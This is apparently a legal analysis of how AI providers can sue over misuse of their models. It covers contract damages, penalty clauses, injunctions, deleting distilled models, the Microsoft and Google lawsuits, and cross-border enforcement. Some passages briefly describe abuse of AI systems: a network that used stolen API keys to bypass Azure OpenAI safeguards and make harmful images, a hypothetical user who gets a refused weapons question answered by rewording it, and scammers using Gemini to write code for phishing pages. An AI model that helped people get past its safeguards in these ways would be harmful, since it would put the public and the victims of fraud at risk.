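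The judge distinguished general damages, which follow directly from a breach, from special damages, which arise from the parties' particular circumstances. X's loss could only count as special damages, so X could recover only if the nonprofit knew or had reason to know of the risk when it accepted the terms in 2019. The nonprofit couldn't have foreseen then that Elon Musk would buy the company and restore the banned accounts. X replied that its terms warned users that policies could change, but the judge thought this argument would make everything foreseeable. X also conceded that it would have had no damages if the nonprofit had collected the posts but published nothing.

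*Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the judge for possibly merging the question of whether a breach caused harm with the question of how to calculate the award. A breach can cause real harm that nobody foresaw at signing. X, formerly Twitter, appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one appeals judge questioned its damages claim.

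AI providers should find foreseeability easier to prove. A customer can tell from a training ban that the provider fears losing business to a competing model. But after a weapons attack, much of the provider's own loss would be damage to its reputation, and California courts don't award contract damages for that.

### Why X's access claim failed, and how it came back

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, X brought an access claim like the one a provider could bring over fake accounts. In May 2024 Judge Alsup accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data and that X had alleged a breach, but he dismissed the claim because the only loss X had plausibly described came from the copying and sale of posts. X had mentioned reduced server capacity without describing any servers that slowed down or failed. Alsup noted that California may allow nominal damages, a token sum where there is no actual loss, but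 he required a loss connected to the unauthorized access.

The claim later came back. In November 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's second *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* order (2024) allowed X to proceed with two new theories of loss:

- **Server costs.** Scrapers made up only 3 to 5 percent of X's traffic but 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site. X said it needed 10 to 20 percent more server capacity because of them, at a cost of more than $100 million a year.
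- **Lost fees.** Without Bright Data's tools, its customers would have had to pay X for access to its API. Alsup thought this theory might not survive the evidence, but he found it plausible.

No court tested either theory at trial. The two companies reached a settlement in principle in June 2025 (Eslinger, 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*).

Neither theory fits an AI provider well. Paid API requests don't damage its servers because, as Variant points out, they use the capacity it sells. A claim for lost fees is stronger where fake accounts use free credits or flat-rate plans. If a $20 account collects answers that would cost $500 through the API, the provider can point to the $480 difference. But if it had already banned the company, it would struggle to argue that it would have sold it those answers at full price. It would do better to claim what it spent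 on running the model and investigating the accounts.

### A $5 million clause

A provider could avoid these arguments by fixing the sum owed for a breach in advance. For example, its standard terms could require any customer who breaks any usage restriction to pay $5 million.

Under section 1671 of California's Civil Code, a contract clause that fixes damages in advance is valid between businesses unless the customer proves that it was unreasonable when they made the contract. Courts ask whether the sum bears a reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have expected. A clause that charges the same for sharing a password as for copying a leading model would probably fail this test. A clause that covers only the training of rival models has a better chance, because that loss can be large and is hard to calculate. In consumer contracts the presumption is reversed, and the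 clause is void unless the actual loss would be impracticable or extremely difficult to calculate.

In the EU, the unfair terms directive lists disproportionate compensation among the terms that may be unfair. In *Asbeek Brusse* (2013), a case about a Dutch tenancy, the CJEU held that courts can't rewrite unfair penalties, just as they can't rewrite other unfair terms. The court added in 2021 and 2022 that a business whose clause is struck out can't claim the compensation that national law would otherwise have given it. Those cases concerned ordinary defaults, and a judge might treat someone who sought a weapon differently. Even so, a European provider with an excessive clause could lose both its $5 million and its $300, and an overbroad indemnity carries the same risk.

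German law also limits fixed damages in standard business terms. The sum may not exceed the normally expected loss, and the customer must remain free to prove a smaller loss. A penalty meant to deter can be higher, but German courts have rejected flat penalties that ignore how serious the breach was. A penalty that two companies negotiated individually is much safer, because the commercial code removes the judge's general power to reduce it. Under the Irish law in OpenAI's and Anthropic's European business contracts, courts still ask whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss.

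Article 585 of China's Civil Code lets a court reduce an agreed sum that is excessively higher than the loss, if the party in breach asks. Under the 2023 interpretation, courts generally treat a sum as excessive when it is more than 30 percent above the loss. For a loss of $520,000, the limit is $676,000. If the provider proved its full $4 million loss, the limit would be $5.2 million and the agreed sum would fall within it. Courts generally refuse to reduce the sum for a party that broke the contract in bad faith, which could include a rival that used fake accounts. But the clause is also a standard term, so a court may find it void under Article 497 for unreasonably increasing the customer's liability.

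| System | $20 subscriber, $300 loss | Rival, $520,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| California | Almost certainly void | Probably void if it covers every breach; arguable if limited to training |
| Germany | Ineffective | Probably ineffective unless negotiated |
| China | Probably void; otherwise cut to about $390 | Open to reduction to about $676,000, unless the breach was in bad faith or Article 497 voids the clause |

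A sum that grows with the breach is easier to defend. At five cents for every answer used in training, the rival would owe $500,000, which is close to the provable loss. X has used such a charge, setting $15,000 for every million posts that someone views beyond a daily limit. Even so, in the ruling on Bright Data's antitrust counterclaims, Alsup found that the term threatened "otherwise daring traders into submission", according to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025).

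### Orders to stop

An injunction can do more for safety than damages, because a court can fine or imprison someone who disobeys it. The same is broadly true of specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Courts in the US, the EU and China grant these orders on different conditions.

American courts normally remedy a breach with money. To get a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial, a provider must show that it will probably win, that it faces harm money can't repair, and that the hardships and the public interest favor an order. Uncertainty about the size of a loss can shrink a damages claim, but it helps show that money can't repair the harm. A preliminary injunction usually takes weeks or months, but in an emergency a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side. That order expires within 14 days unless the judge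 extends it.

In Germany, an order to keep the promise is the ordinary remedy, and the claimant doesn't have to show that money would be inadequate. Courts can issue interim orders within days, but often refuse if the claimant has known about the breach for more than a month or two. A party that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. If an interim order later turns out to have been unjustified, the claimant must pay for the loss the order caused.

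Article 580 of China's Civil Code also allows claims for performance, unless performance is impossible, unsuitable for compulsory enforcement or too expensive, or the claimant waited too long to request it. A Chinese court must decide an urgent request for an interim order within 48 hours and can require the applicant to provide security.

All of this is slow compared with a chatbot, which can give a dangerous answer in under a minute. A court can order the user in the weapons example to stop seeking such help from the provider's models, but he will keep what he has already learned. Since the provider can close his account without a court, the order would mainly matter if he came back under another name, and it wouldn't cover other companies' models. If the provider has evidence of a plot, calling the police is far more useful, since they can search his home and arrest him.

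An injunction could stop the rival from collecting more answers and from doing any new training on them. But the rival broke its promise when it trained the model, so later sales of that model may not be breaches unless the terms also forbid using or selling it.

### Could a court order the model destroyed?

No court in the three systems appears to have ordered the deletion of an AI model for breach of a provider's terms. The closest examples come from settlements. Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations* describes an agreed order that permanently barred two software companies from LinkedIn and required them to destroy the data they had collected. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed with the FTC to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. The FTC was enforcing a statute against deceptive practices, and a private company suing for breach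 of contract can't use that statute.

German law offers the best argument for deleting the rival's model when the contract has no special clause. Damages there are meant first to restore the situation that would exist without the breach, with money as the fallback. If the rival had kept its promise, its model wouldn't exist in its present form, so the provider could ask for the model's deletion. The rival would answer that restoration is disproportionately expensive, in which case it may pay money instead. Chinese law also allows claims to restore the original position after a party terminates a contract, but a judge would probably hesitate to apply that to a product the customer built itself.

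In the US, a provider has the best chance of getting a rival's model deleted if the rival explicitly promised to delete any model trained in breach of the terms. A judge asked to enforce that promise would weigh the hardship to the rival against the harm to the provider. If the rival spent $50 million on its model and the breach cost the provider $520,000, deletion looks excessive, particularly if the provider's outputs were a small part of the training data. The judge would be less sympathetic to a rival that had used fraudulent accounts. Copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, but that is little help to a provider that has no copyright in its outputs.

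A narrower order might be easier to obtain. Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. If the rival used the provider's answers only in the last stage, the judge could order it to return to an earlier copy and train from there without them. If it used them from the start, nobody can reliably remove their influence, and the judge would have to choose between an order covering the whole model and a monetary award.

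The provider would also have to check that the rival complied. The rival could keep a hidden copy, or train a second model on the first one's answers before deleting it. A judge can require sworn statements and appoint an expert to inspect the rival's systems, which is realistic when the company has offices and records nearby. If the rival has already published the weights, other people have copies. A US injunction binds the defendant, its agents and people who knowingly help it disobey, so it wouldn't require an unconnected developer to delete a downloaded copy.

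## Lawsuits against AI misuse that rest on other laws

Contract damages for misuse are often tiny, and providers have mostly relied on other laws when suing over it. Microsoft sued a network that used stolen credentials to access its AI models, and Google sued the sellers of a phishing kit that used its AI model, Gemini. None of Microsoft's seven claims was for breach of contract, and reports of Google's complaint mention no contract claim either. The providers' terms still played some indirect role.

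### Microsoft and the stolen keys

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. On December 19, 2024, it sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported. Two months later it identified some of them in its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Microsoft alleges that they took its paying customers' API keys, bypassed the service's safeguards and sold access to others, who made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

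The four named defendants appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft traced another supplier to Austria and three users to Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to refile them.

The complaint contains these claims:

- **Computer fraud**, for entering Microsoft's computers without authorization.
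- **Circumvention**, in two claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), for getting around technical locks and for supplying others with the means to do so.
- **Trademark**, because the images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source.
- **Racketeering**, under a federal statute known as RICO, for running an organized group that repeatedly committed fraud.
- **Trespass to chattels**, meaning interference with someone's movable property, in this case servers.
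- **Interference with contract**, for using up the balances of the customers whose keys the group had stolen.

Microsoft did not explain why it did not sue for breach of contract, but the likely reason is that the customers who had accepted its terms were the scheme's victims.

Microsoft used its terms to show that the images were harmful and that only licensed customers could use the service. It also sued three users for using stolen access, even though, as far as it could tell, they had made nothing that the terms forbid.

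The statutes also offered far more money than a contract claim would. The DMCA lets a court award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss. Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. RICO adds triple damages and legal fees. Microsoft may not be able to collect any of this from people in Iran or Vietnam.

A Virginia court needs some connection between a foreign defendant and Virginia. Microsoft argued that the group had chosen web addresses ending in .org and .net, which depend on registries in Reston, Virginia, and had stored images on an Amazon server in the state. The registry argument is weak by itself, because it would let Virginia judges hear cases against nearly anyone with such an address. As a fallback, Microsoft invoked Rule 4(k)(2) of the federal rules of procedure, which lets a court count a foreigner's contacts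 with the whole country if no single state could hear the case. That rule covers only claims under federal law, so a provider suing only for breach of contract couldn't use it.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft says that members of the group blamed one another online after the seizure, and that some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse the rest. Others posted the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the US and abroad.

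The seizure came late for safety purposes. According to Microsoft's own complaint, the company had ended use of the stolen credentials by replacing them in September 2024, three months before it sued. The suit led to the seizure of the website, identified some defendants and perhaps deterred some misuse. Law360's docket page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), records the seizure but no final judgment.

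### Google and the Outsider phishing kit

On June 12, 2026, Google sued 25 unnamed people in federal court in Manhattan. It alleged that they were based in China and ran Outsider, a phishing kit for building fake websites that trick people into entering passwords or card numbers. The kit cost as little as $88 a week and included more than 290 templates imitating real companies and agencies. The sellers also taught customers to have Gemini write code for a web page, which Outsider then converted into a fake site. The Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) reported that Google called the suit its first legal action over the use of Gemini to scam American consumers.

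The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google's allegations link Outsider to 9,000 fake websites and 1.59 million web addresses between mid-November 2025 and mid-April 2026. Android users allegedly received 2.5 million messages linking to its sites in two weeks that spring. Google estimated more than 100,000 victims and losses in the millions, while the FBI attributed 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses to the service since July 2023. None of these figures measures how much Gemini contributed, and the templates alone would have produced many of the fake sites.

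*Google Turns To RICO in Battle Against 'Outsider Enterprise' Cybercriminals* (Yona, 2026) reports that Google sued the group for racketeering based on wire fraud, racketeering conspiracy, trademark infringement, unfair competition and false advertising. Google had included a computer-fraud claim in *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a suit over a network of infected devices, but such a claim would have been harder to bring against this group because anyone with an account can ask Gemini for web code. A racketeering claim can cover the whole group, while a contract claim would have worked only against people whom Google could tie to particular accounts.

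Google could bring trademark claims because the scammers put its name on fake pages. The company said this lent "a false veneer of legitimacy" to the fraud (Brittain, 2026, *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit*). A provider whose model had helped someone make a pathogen would have no trademark in the result.

Judge Victor Marrero granted Google a temporary restraining order against the "Outsider Enterprise" phishing group, according to Denish. A later order barred the group from using Gemini "and other artificial intelligence tools" for text-message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. An injunction for breach of contract wouldn't have covered other companies' tools.

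At the same time, the FBI seized domains and about $100,000 in cryptocurrency and redirected thousands of phishing addresses. The Telegram bot that sold Outsider licences went offline. Yet by September 3, the kit had generated 700 new pages, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*. Google had warned in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* that "Litigation alone won't end this." The suit still appears to be pending.

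### A case where contract was pleaded too

Microsoft did claim breach of contract in a 2026 suit about code-signing certificates, which mark a program as trusted in Windows. Two of the defendants had used shell companies and forged identity documents to open more than 580 accounts with Microsoft's signing service. They sold the certificates to criminals, who used them to disguise malware. Because these defendants had opened the accounts themselves, Microsoft could hold them to its terms.

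A federal judge in New York granted Microsoft a preliminary injunction on May 22, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026). The judge found that Microsoft would probably win on its statutory and common-law claims, and ordered outside companies to keep a domain name out of the defendants' control. Microsoft had already revoked more than 200 certificates, but the defendants continued. The ruling is a good precedent for an AI provider trying to stop someone from distilling its model through hundreds of fake accounts. However, Microsoft also had computer-fraud, racketeering and trademark claims, and the ruling doesn't establish that a contract claim alone would have been enough.

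### When access is unauthorized

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A company can also sue under the Act, usually by showing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. For decades, American courts disagreed about whether breaking a computer's rules of use violated the Act.

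The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to him, such as particular files or databases, not by using open parts for an improper purpose. The majority worried that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer.

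In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can close off part of a computer, or whether a contract or policy can too. If a contract can, a provider might be able to enforce an access clause under the CFAA. The clause would have to bar a category of people or close off part of the service outright, because *Van Buren* rules out limits that depend on the user's purpose.

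In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Power ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it entered Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The court held that Power had no authorization once it received the letter. Facebook eventually recovered about $80,000.

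Under these rulings, contract terms play an indirect role. They let a provider close an account, and once the provider has individually notified the customer of the closure, the customer's next visit can count as unauthorized access. The company in the training example would take a much larger risk by returning under new names after such a notice than by ignoring the training ban.

Even then, the CFAA has two limits. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that it probably doesn't cover pages open to everyone, so a chatbot that works without an account gets little protection. The statute also compensates only for technical harm and the cost of responding to it. A provider could recover what it spent investigating the fake accounts, but not the revenue from customers it lost to the distilled model.

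### Locks, servers and secrets

The DMCA's **anti-circumvention rule** forbids getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A model's answers probably have no copyright, so a provider must show that the measure controls access to some other work that does. Microsoft pointed to its own software, including the code that filters prompts and images. But someone who gets past a filter receives an answer and never sees the filter's code, so a judge could decide that the filter controls access to the unprotected answer rather than to the software.

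It is also unclear whether using a stolen key counts as circumvention. In 2004 a federal judge in New York held in *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* that entering someone else's valid password isn't circumvention, because the lock works as designed. Other judges have disagreed. The Federal Circuit also requires the circumvention to have some connection to copyright infringement, but the Ninth Circuit doesn't.

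**Trespass to chattels** normally requires harm to the computer system. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel workers. California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the messages hadn't damaged or slowed its computers. Virginia was a more favorable place for Microsoft to sue, since a federal judge there had accepted damage to a company's goodwill as harm in a 1998 spam case brought by America Online. Paid API requests would rarely cause the harm California requires.

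**Trade secret law** may help against distillation, even though single answers aren't secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a bot had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking enough quotes could amount to improperly acquiring the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could argue that ten million answers reveal its model in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because a distiller gets an imitation of the model, not a copy of its weights. The claim would be stronger if the distiller had used false names.

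### The closest European and Chinese rules

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right, at least where the person breaks through a security measure and the case isn't minor. It also covers people who supply passwords or tools for such attacks. Under its preamble, a breach of terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if it is the only thing that makes the access unauthorized, which settles much of the question that *Van Buren* left open. In Germany, section 202a of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who overcomes special protection to reach data not meant for them, and the victim can generally claim damages.

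Article 285 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who take data from a computer system by intruding or by other technical means, and people who knowingly supply tools for doing so. Only serious cases qualify, but illegal earnings of 5,000 yuan are enough. Chinese authorities have interpreted "intruding" more broadly than the US Supreme Court might. In a 2017 guiding case from the national prosecutor's office, an employee gave his login to an outsider, who downloaded company data. This counted as intrusion because it went beyond the account's authorized use.

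The table gives the likely position under these computer-misuse laws.

| Conduct | US (CFAA) | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a stolen API key | Unauthorized access | Probably an offence | An offence if serious |
| Returns under a false name after an individual ban | Probably unauthorized | Probably no offence | Unclear |
| Uses his own account for a forbidden purpose | No violation | No offence | Probably no offence |

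### A would-be attacker with a valid account

The user in the weapons example belongs in the table's last row. He is a paying customer, and the provider lets him send prompts. His purpose breaks the terms, but purpose doesn't matter after *Van Buren*. The provider could argue that its safeguards close off part of the model, and that he entered that part by rewording a refused question. But he used the same text box as every other customer, and the model generated a new answer rather than opening a stored file. Even if a judge accepted the argument, the provider's $300 loss is far below the $5,000 minimum.

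The other laws give the provider few further grounds to sue the user. He has not copied any copyrighted work, slowed any server or learned any of the provider's trade secrets. His notes carry no trademark, and no racketeering group is involved.

California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, comes closest to supporting a claim. It covers anyone who knowingly uses computer services "without permission", sets no $5,000 minimum loss, and lets a court award legal fees. The provider would argue that its terms never gave permission for weapons work. *Power Ventures* is again an obstacle, because the Ninth Circuit applied this statute to Power only for what it did after receiving Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Breach of contract is therefore the provider's only solid claim while the account is open.

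The case against him is stronger if the provider explicitly bans him and he deliberately returns under another name. Under its 2022 charging policy, the Justice Department doesn't prosecute people merely for breaking a public website's terms, for example by creating a fictitious account. Prosecutors don't need to prove a $5,000 loss for the basic CFAA offence, and the maximum sentence rises from one year to five if he acted to further another crime. He can also be charged with this offence before he has taken a substantial step towards a weapon. The provider needs proof that he received notice of the ban, so a message that names the account and revokes all further access, with a record that he opened it, is more useful than a silent block.

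## Suing and collecting across borders

A provider can close a foreign customer's account in seconds, but a judgment against that customer is not automatically enforceable outside the country where the court sits. A cross-border dispute raises three questions: which court may hear the case, which country's law applies, and whether a court where the defendant keeps its assets will enforce the judgment. A San Francisco court might hear a suit against a Beijing company under California law, but the provider would still need a Beijing court to enforce the judgment against the company's bank account there.

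The parties can usually agree on the court and the governing law in advance, but the contract can't control where the customer keeps its money. This hardly matters in the weapons example, because no provider would hire translators and foreign lawyers to collect $300. In the training example, where that money is can determine whether the ban has any practical effect.

### What the providers' terms choose

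Anthropic's commercial terms send most disputes to binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. The parties first have 45 days to settle. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement allowed 60 days, then sent the dispute to an arbitrator from National Arbitration and Mediation, a US firm, who could hear it by phone, by video, on paper or in San Francisco. The agreement made no separate arrangement for European customers. According to ConductAtlas, the January 2026 version still names courts for claims "Without prejudice to Section 15", which was the arbitration section in the May 2025 text.

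| Contract | Claims for money | Injunctions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customer in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK | Arbitration in Dublin | Irish courts | Irish |
| Anthropic, business customer elsewhere | Arbitration in San Francisco | California courts | California |
| OpenAI, business customer in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK (May 2025 text) | Arbitration, remotely or in San Francisco | Dublin courts | Irish |
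| OpenAI, business customer elsewhere (May 2025 text) | Arbitration, remotely or in San Francisco | San Francisco courts | California |
| OpenAI, consumer in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK | The consumer's local courts | The consumer's local courts | The consumer's home law |
| OpenAI, work use of a consumer service in the same countries | San Francisco courts | San Francisco courts | California |

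Outside Europe, OpenAI's consumer terms also provide for arbitration. DeepSeek's 2025 terms specified Chinese law and the courts of the company's place of registration, Hangzhou.

A customer who accepts a forum clause agrees in advance that the chosen court may hear the case. Microsoft had no such agreement with the group that stole its customers' keys, so it had to rely on web addresses registered in Virginia to argue that the court could hear its case.

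Both companies' terms let a party ask a court for an injunction despite the arbitration clause. This works well for getting an urgent order against a nearby customer, but badly across borders, because courts enforce foreign awards of money much more readily than foreign injunctions.

### What a European consumer keeps

EU law overrides many of these choices for consumers. Under the Brussels I Recast, the EU's regulation on jurisdiction and judgments, consumers may sue a business in their home courts if it directs its activities to their country. The business may sue them only there. The parties can't agree otherwise before a dispute arises, except to give the consumer more courts to choose from.

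Article 6 of Rome I, the EU regulation on the law governing contracts, lets the parties to a consumer contract choose a foreign law, but the consumer keeps any protection of their home law that a contract can't remove.

In *VKI v. Amazon* (C-191/15, 2016), an Austrian consumer association challenged a clause in Amazon's terms that applied Luxembourg law to its sales from Luxembourg to Austrian consumers. The CJEU held that such a clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the chosen law applies, without telling them that they also keep the mandatory protection of their home law. A business that omits this information may therefore be unable to enforce its choice-of-law clause.

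OpenAI's European terms avoid the problem for private use by choosing the law of the user's home country and allowing either side to go to the user's local courts. Its rule for business use is more doubtful. Anyone who uses the service commercially is switched to California law and San Francisco courts, and this rule overrides the rest of the terms. A German teacher who mostly chats about holidays and sometimes plans a lesson would probably still count as a consumer, even if the terms treat her as a business user. The terms also include a general reservation of statutory rights, which helps OpenAI, but a consumer association could argue that it doesn't explain which law still protects her.

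These rules matter most when a user sues the provider, for example over a closed account. If the would-be attacker lived in Munich, OpenAI's Irish company could sue him only in Germany and under German law.

Companies can choose nearly any law to govern their contracts, although judges in the EU will still apply EU competition law and a few national rules that they regard as essential. A provider that obtains a judgment in Dublin can enforce it in any other EU member state without first getting a local court's approval.

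### SAS Institute v. World Programming

SAS Institute, a North Carolina company, and World Programming, a British company, had a long dispute over a software licence on both sides of the Atlantic. SAS sells software for analysing large datasets, and its customers write programs in SAS's own language. In 2003, World Programming decided to build a competing product that could run the same programs. Over six years it bought twelve copies of the SAS Learning Edition, a cheap version for students. To install each copy, it had to click "Yes" to a licence that prohibited reverse engineering and allowed use only for "non-production purposes".

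World Programming's developers ran the same programs through SAS's software and their own, then changed their code until the results were more alike, as the American appeals judge J. Harvie Wilkinson (2017) explained in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited*. They didn't look at SAS's source code. Distillation is similar, except that the developer sends prompts and adjusts a model instead of a program.

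SAS sued in England in September 2009 and in North Carolina four months later. It lost the licence claim in England because the EU's Software Directive, which then applied there, overrode the licence's ban on studying the program. The English ruling became final in July 2014.

The US courts reached the opposite result. The licence chose North Carolina law, which has no equivalent of the directive. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, held that "reverse engineering" includes studying how a product behaves in order to copy it, even without its source code. It also held that using the Learning Edition to build a commercial rival breached the licence's restriction to non-production purposes. A jury found that World Programming had obtained the software by fraud and engaged in unfair trade practices. The jury set SAS's loss at $26.4 million, and the court tripled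 that to $79.1 million under a state statute.

In 2017 the Fourth Circuit rejected World Programming's argument that the English judgment had already settled the dispute. The two cases rested on different laws, and American courts may refuse to recognize a foreign judgment that conflicts with their own state's policy. The court also refused SAS an injunction, because it considered SAS's worries about collecting the money speculative and expected the size of the award alone to deter World Programming.

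#### England refuses

SAS then asked the High Court in London to enforce only the compensation, without the tripled part. The judge, Cockerill (2018), in *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd*, refused on several grounds:

- The English courts had already ruled on the licence terms that the American fraud claim depended on. The legal name for this bar is issue estoppel, which Wolters Kluwer's *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Limited* lists among the reasons for the refusal.
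- SAS could and should have brought its additional claims in the first English case.
- Enforcement would defeat the policy of the Software Directive, which Cockerill described as preventing "the monopolisation of ideas".
- The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a British blocking statute, prohibits courts from enforcing judgments for multiplied damages. It barred the whole award for unfair trade practices, including the part that only compensated SAS.

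English courts often refuse a foreign judgment because the defendant never accepted the foreign court's authority. World Programming could not use that defence because it had argued the American case on the merits, but SAS still collected nothing through the English courts.

The 1980 Act also lets a British company reclaim the non-compensatory part of multiplied damages. World Programming had not yet paid even the basic compensation, but it won the right to recover two-thirds of whatever it paid, so SAS would have had to collect all $79 million to keep $26 million. SAS ignored the English court's judgment awarding World Programming more than $5.4 million, according to the appeal ruling quoted in GAVC Law's *SAS Institute v World Programming. A complicated enforcement saga continues* (2020).

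#### The fight over collection

SAS had more success in California, where a federal court assigned it the payments that named World Programming customers outside the UK owed the company. SAS then asked for an order making World Programming hand over its income from all customers outside the UK. Before SAS could get one, World Programming obtained an English injunction that prohibited SAS, which had about 637 employees in Britain, from pursuing the order and threatened SAS staff with prison.

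The injunction immediately reduced what SAS could collect. Wilkinson's 2020 opinion in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* reports that SAS collected $623,886 in the three months before the injunction and less than $40,000 in the two months after. World Programming received almost $600,000 from customers in those two months and kept it. SAS had collected about $6 million in all, and the trial judge calculated that the full judgment would take 36 years to pay off at that rate.

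She responded with two orders. One declared that the British repayment rule did not apply to money collected in the US. The other barred World Programming from licensing its software to new customers for use in the US until it had paid. It could keep its existing customers, so it could still earn the money to pay. The Fourth Circuit upheld both orders in March 2020, reasoning that people and companies respond to incentives.

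Two months later the English Court of Appeal restricted SAS again. It held that American courts had authority over World Programming but not over debts located in England, and that the California orders would infringe British sovereignty by reaching those debts. White & Case's *Anti-enforcement injunctions* calls the ruling a rare example of an English court stopping a party from enforcing a judgment in the country that issued it. *The Interference Paradox*, an academic article, argues that the reasoning undermines the traditional basis for such injunctions. The English court, too, was commanding a party before it in order to control what happened in another country.

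The UK Supreme Court gave SAS permission to appeal, but the court's case page, *World Programming Ltd (Respondent/Cross-Appellant) v SAS Institute Inc (Appellant/Cross-Respondent)*, records that the parties withdrew. By then Altair, an American software company that acquired World Programming in 2021, had paid the judgment in full. The North Carolina court lifted its ban on new customers on March 3, 2022.

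#### What it means for training bans

*SAS* is one of the most useful American precedents for a provider suing over distillation. World Programming had learned from the outputs of SAS's product without seeing its code, and the Fourth Circuit still enforced the contract and upheld an award for lost profits. The trial judge rejected SAS's copyright claim, and a separate copyright suit also failed, as Altair reports in *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Lawsuit*. The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether copyright law preempted the contract claim.

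A training ban should also be easier to enforce in Europe than SAS's licence was, because the Software Directive gives API customers little protection. A European judge would therefore have less reason to treat an American judgment on such a ban as contrary to public policy.

SAS weakened its own position by suing first in the defendant's home country, where the law was against it. Its loss there later blocked enforcement of the American judgment. SAS also took tripled damages, which gave World Programming the British repayment claim. A provider that expects to collect abroad has good reason to sue only for its actual loss, and to ask for a separate award on each claim so that a foreign court can enforce one without the others.

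World Programming and the company that bought it wanted access to new customers in the American market, and that seems to be why the money was finally paid. A distiller that sells only in its own country, or gives its model away for download, loses much less if an American judge bars it from that market.

### A California judgment in Beijing

Suppose the company in the training example is based in Beijing and keeps all its money there. It collected the provider's answers through accounts opened under false names. The provider sues in San Francisco, neither side insists on arbitration, and the court awards $520,000 for breach of contract and $1.5 million in punitive damages for fraud.

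To sue a Chinese company, the provider first has to serve it properly with the court papers. China and the US both belong to the 1965 Hague Service Convention, but China objects to service by post, so the provider has to send translated documents to the Ministry of Justice in Beijing. This can take many months. An American judge may allow service by email because of the delay, although American courts disagree about whether the convention permits it. The convention also lets a judge rule against an absent defendant if six months pass without proof of delivery. A judgment obtained in either way can be valid in California but unenforceable in China, because a Chinese court will check whether the company was lawfully summoned.

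Under Article 299 of China's Civil Procedure Law, as amended in 2023 and in force since January 2024, Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments on the basis of a treaty or reciprocity, meaning that the other country would enforce Chinese judgments. China and the US have no treaty on judgments. Two Hague conventions could fill the gap, but neither is in force between the two countries.

| Convention | Main use | US | EU | China |
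|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of Court, 2005 | Judgments from a court that two businesses chose exclusively | Signed 2009, not ratified | In force since 2015 | Signed 2017, not ratified |
| Judgments, 2019 | Most other civil and commercial judgments | Signed 2022, not ratified | In force since 2023, except in Denmark | Not signed |

The 2005 convention doesn't cover consumer contracts, the 2019 convention doesn't cover intellectual property, and both allow courts to refuse damages that go beyond the actual loss.

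The provider therefore has to rely on reciprocity, and its chances are fairly good. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million against the helicopter maker Robinson. In 2017 a court in Wuhan cited that case when it enforced a Los Angeles judgment of about $147,000 over a sham sale of shares. Chinese judges used to look for a precedent of this kind. The Supreme People's Court's January 2022 guidelines generally require only that the foreign country's law would allow enforcement of a Chinese judgment. A lower court still needs the Supreme People's Court's approval before it rules on reciprocity grounds, so the top court will review any politically sensitive case.

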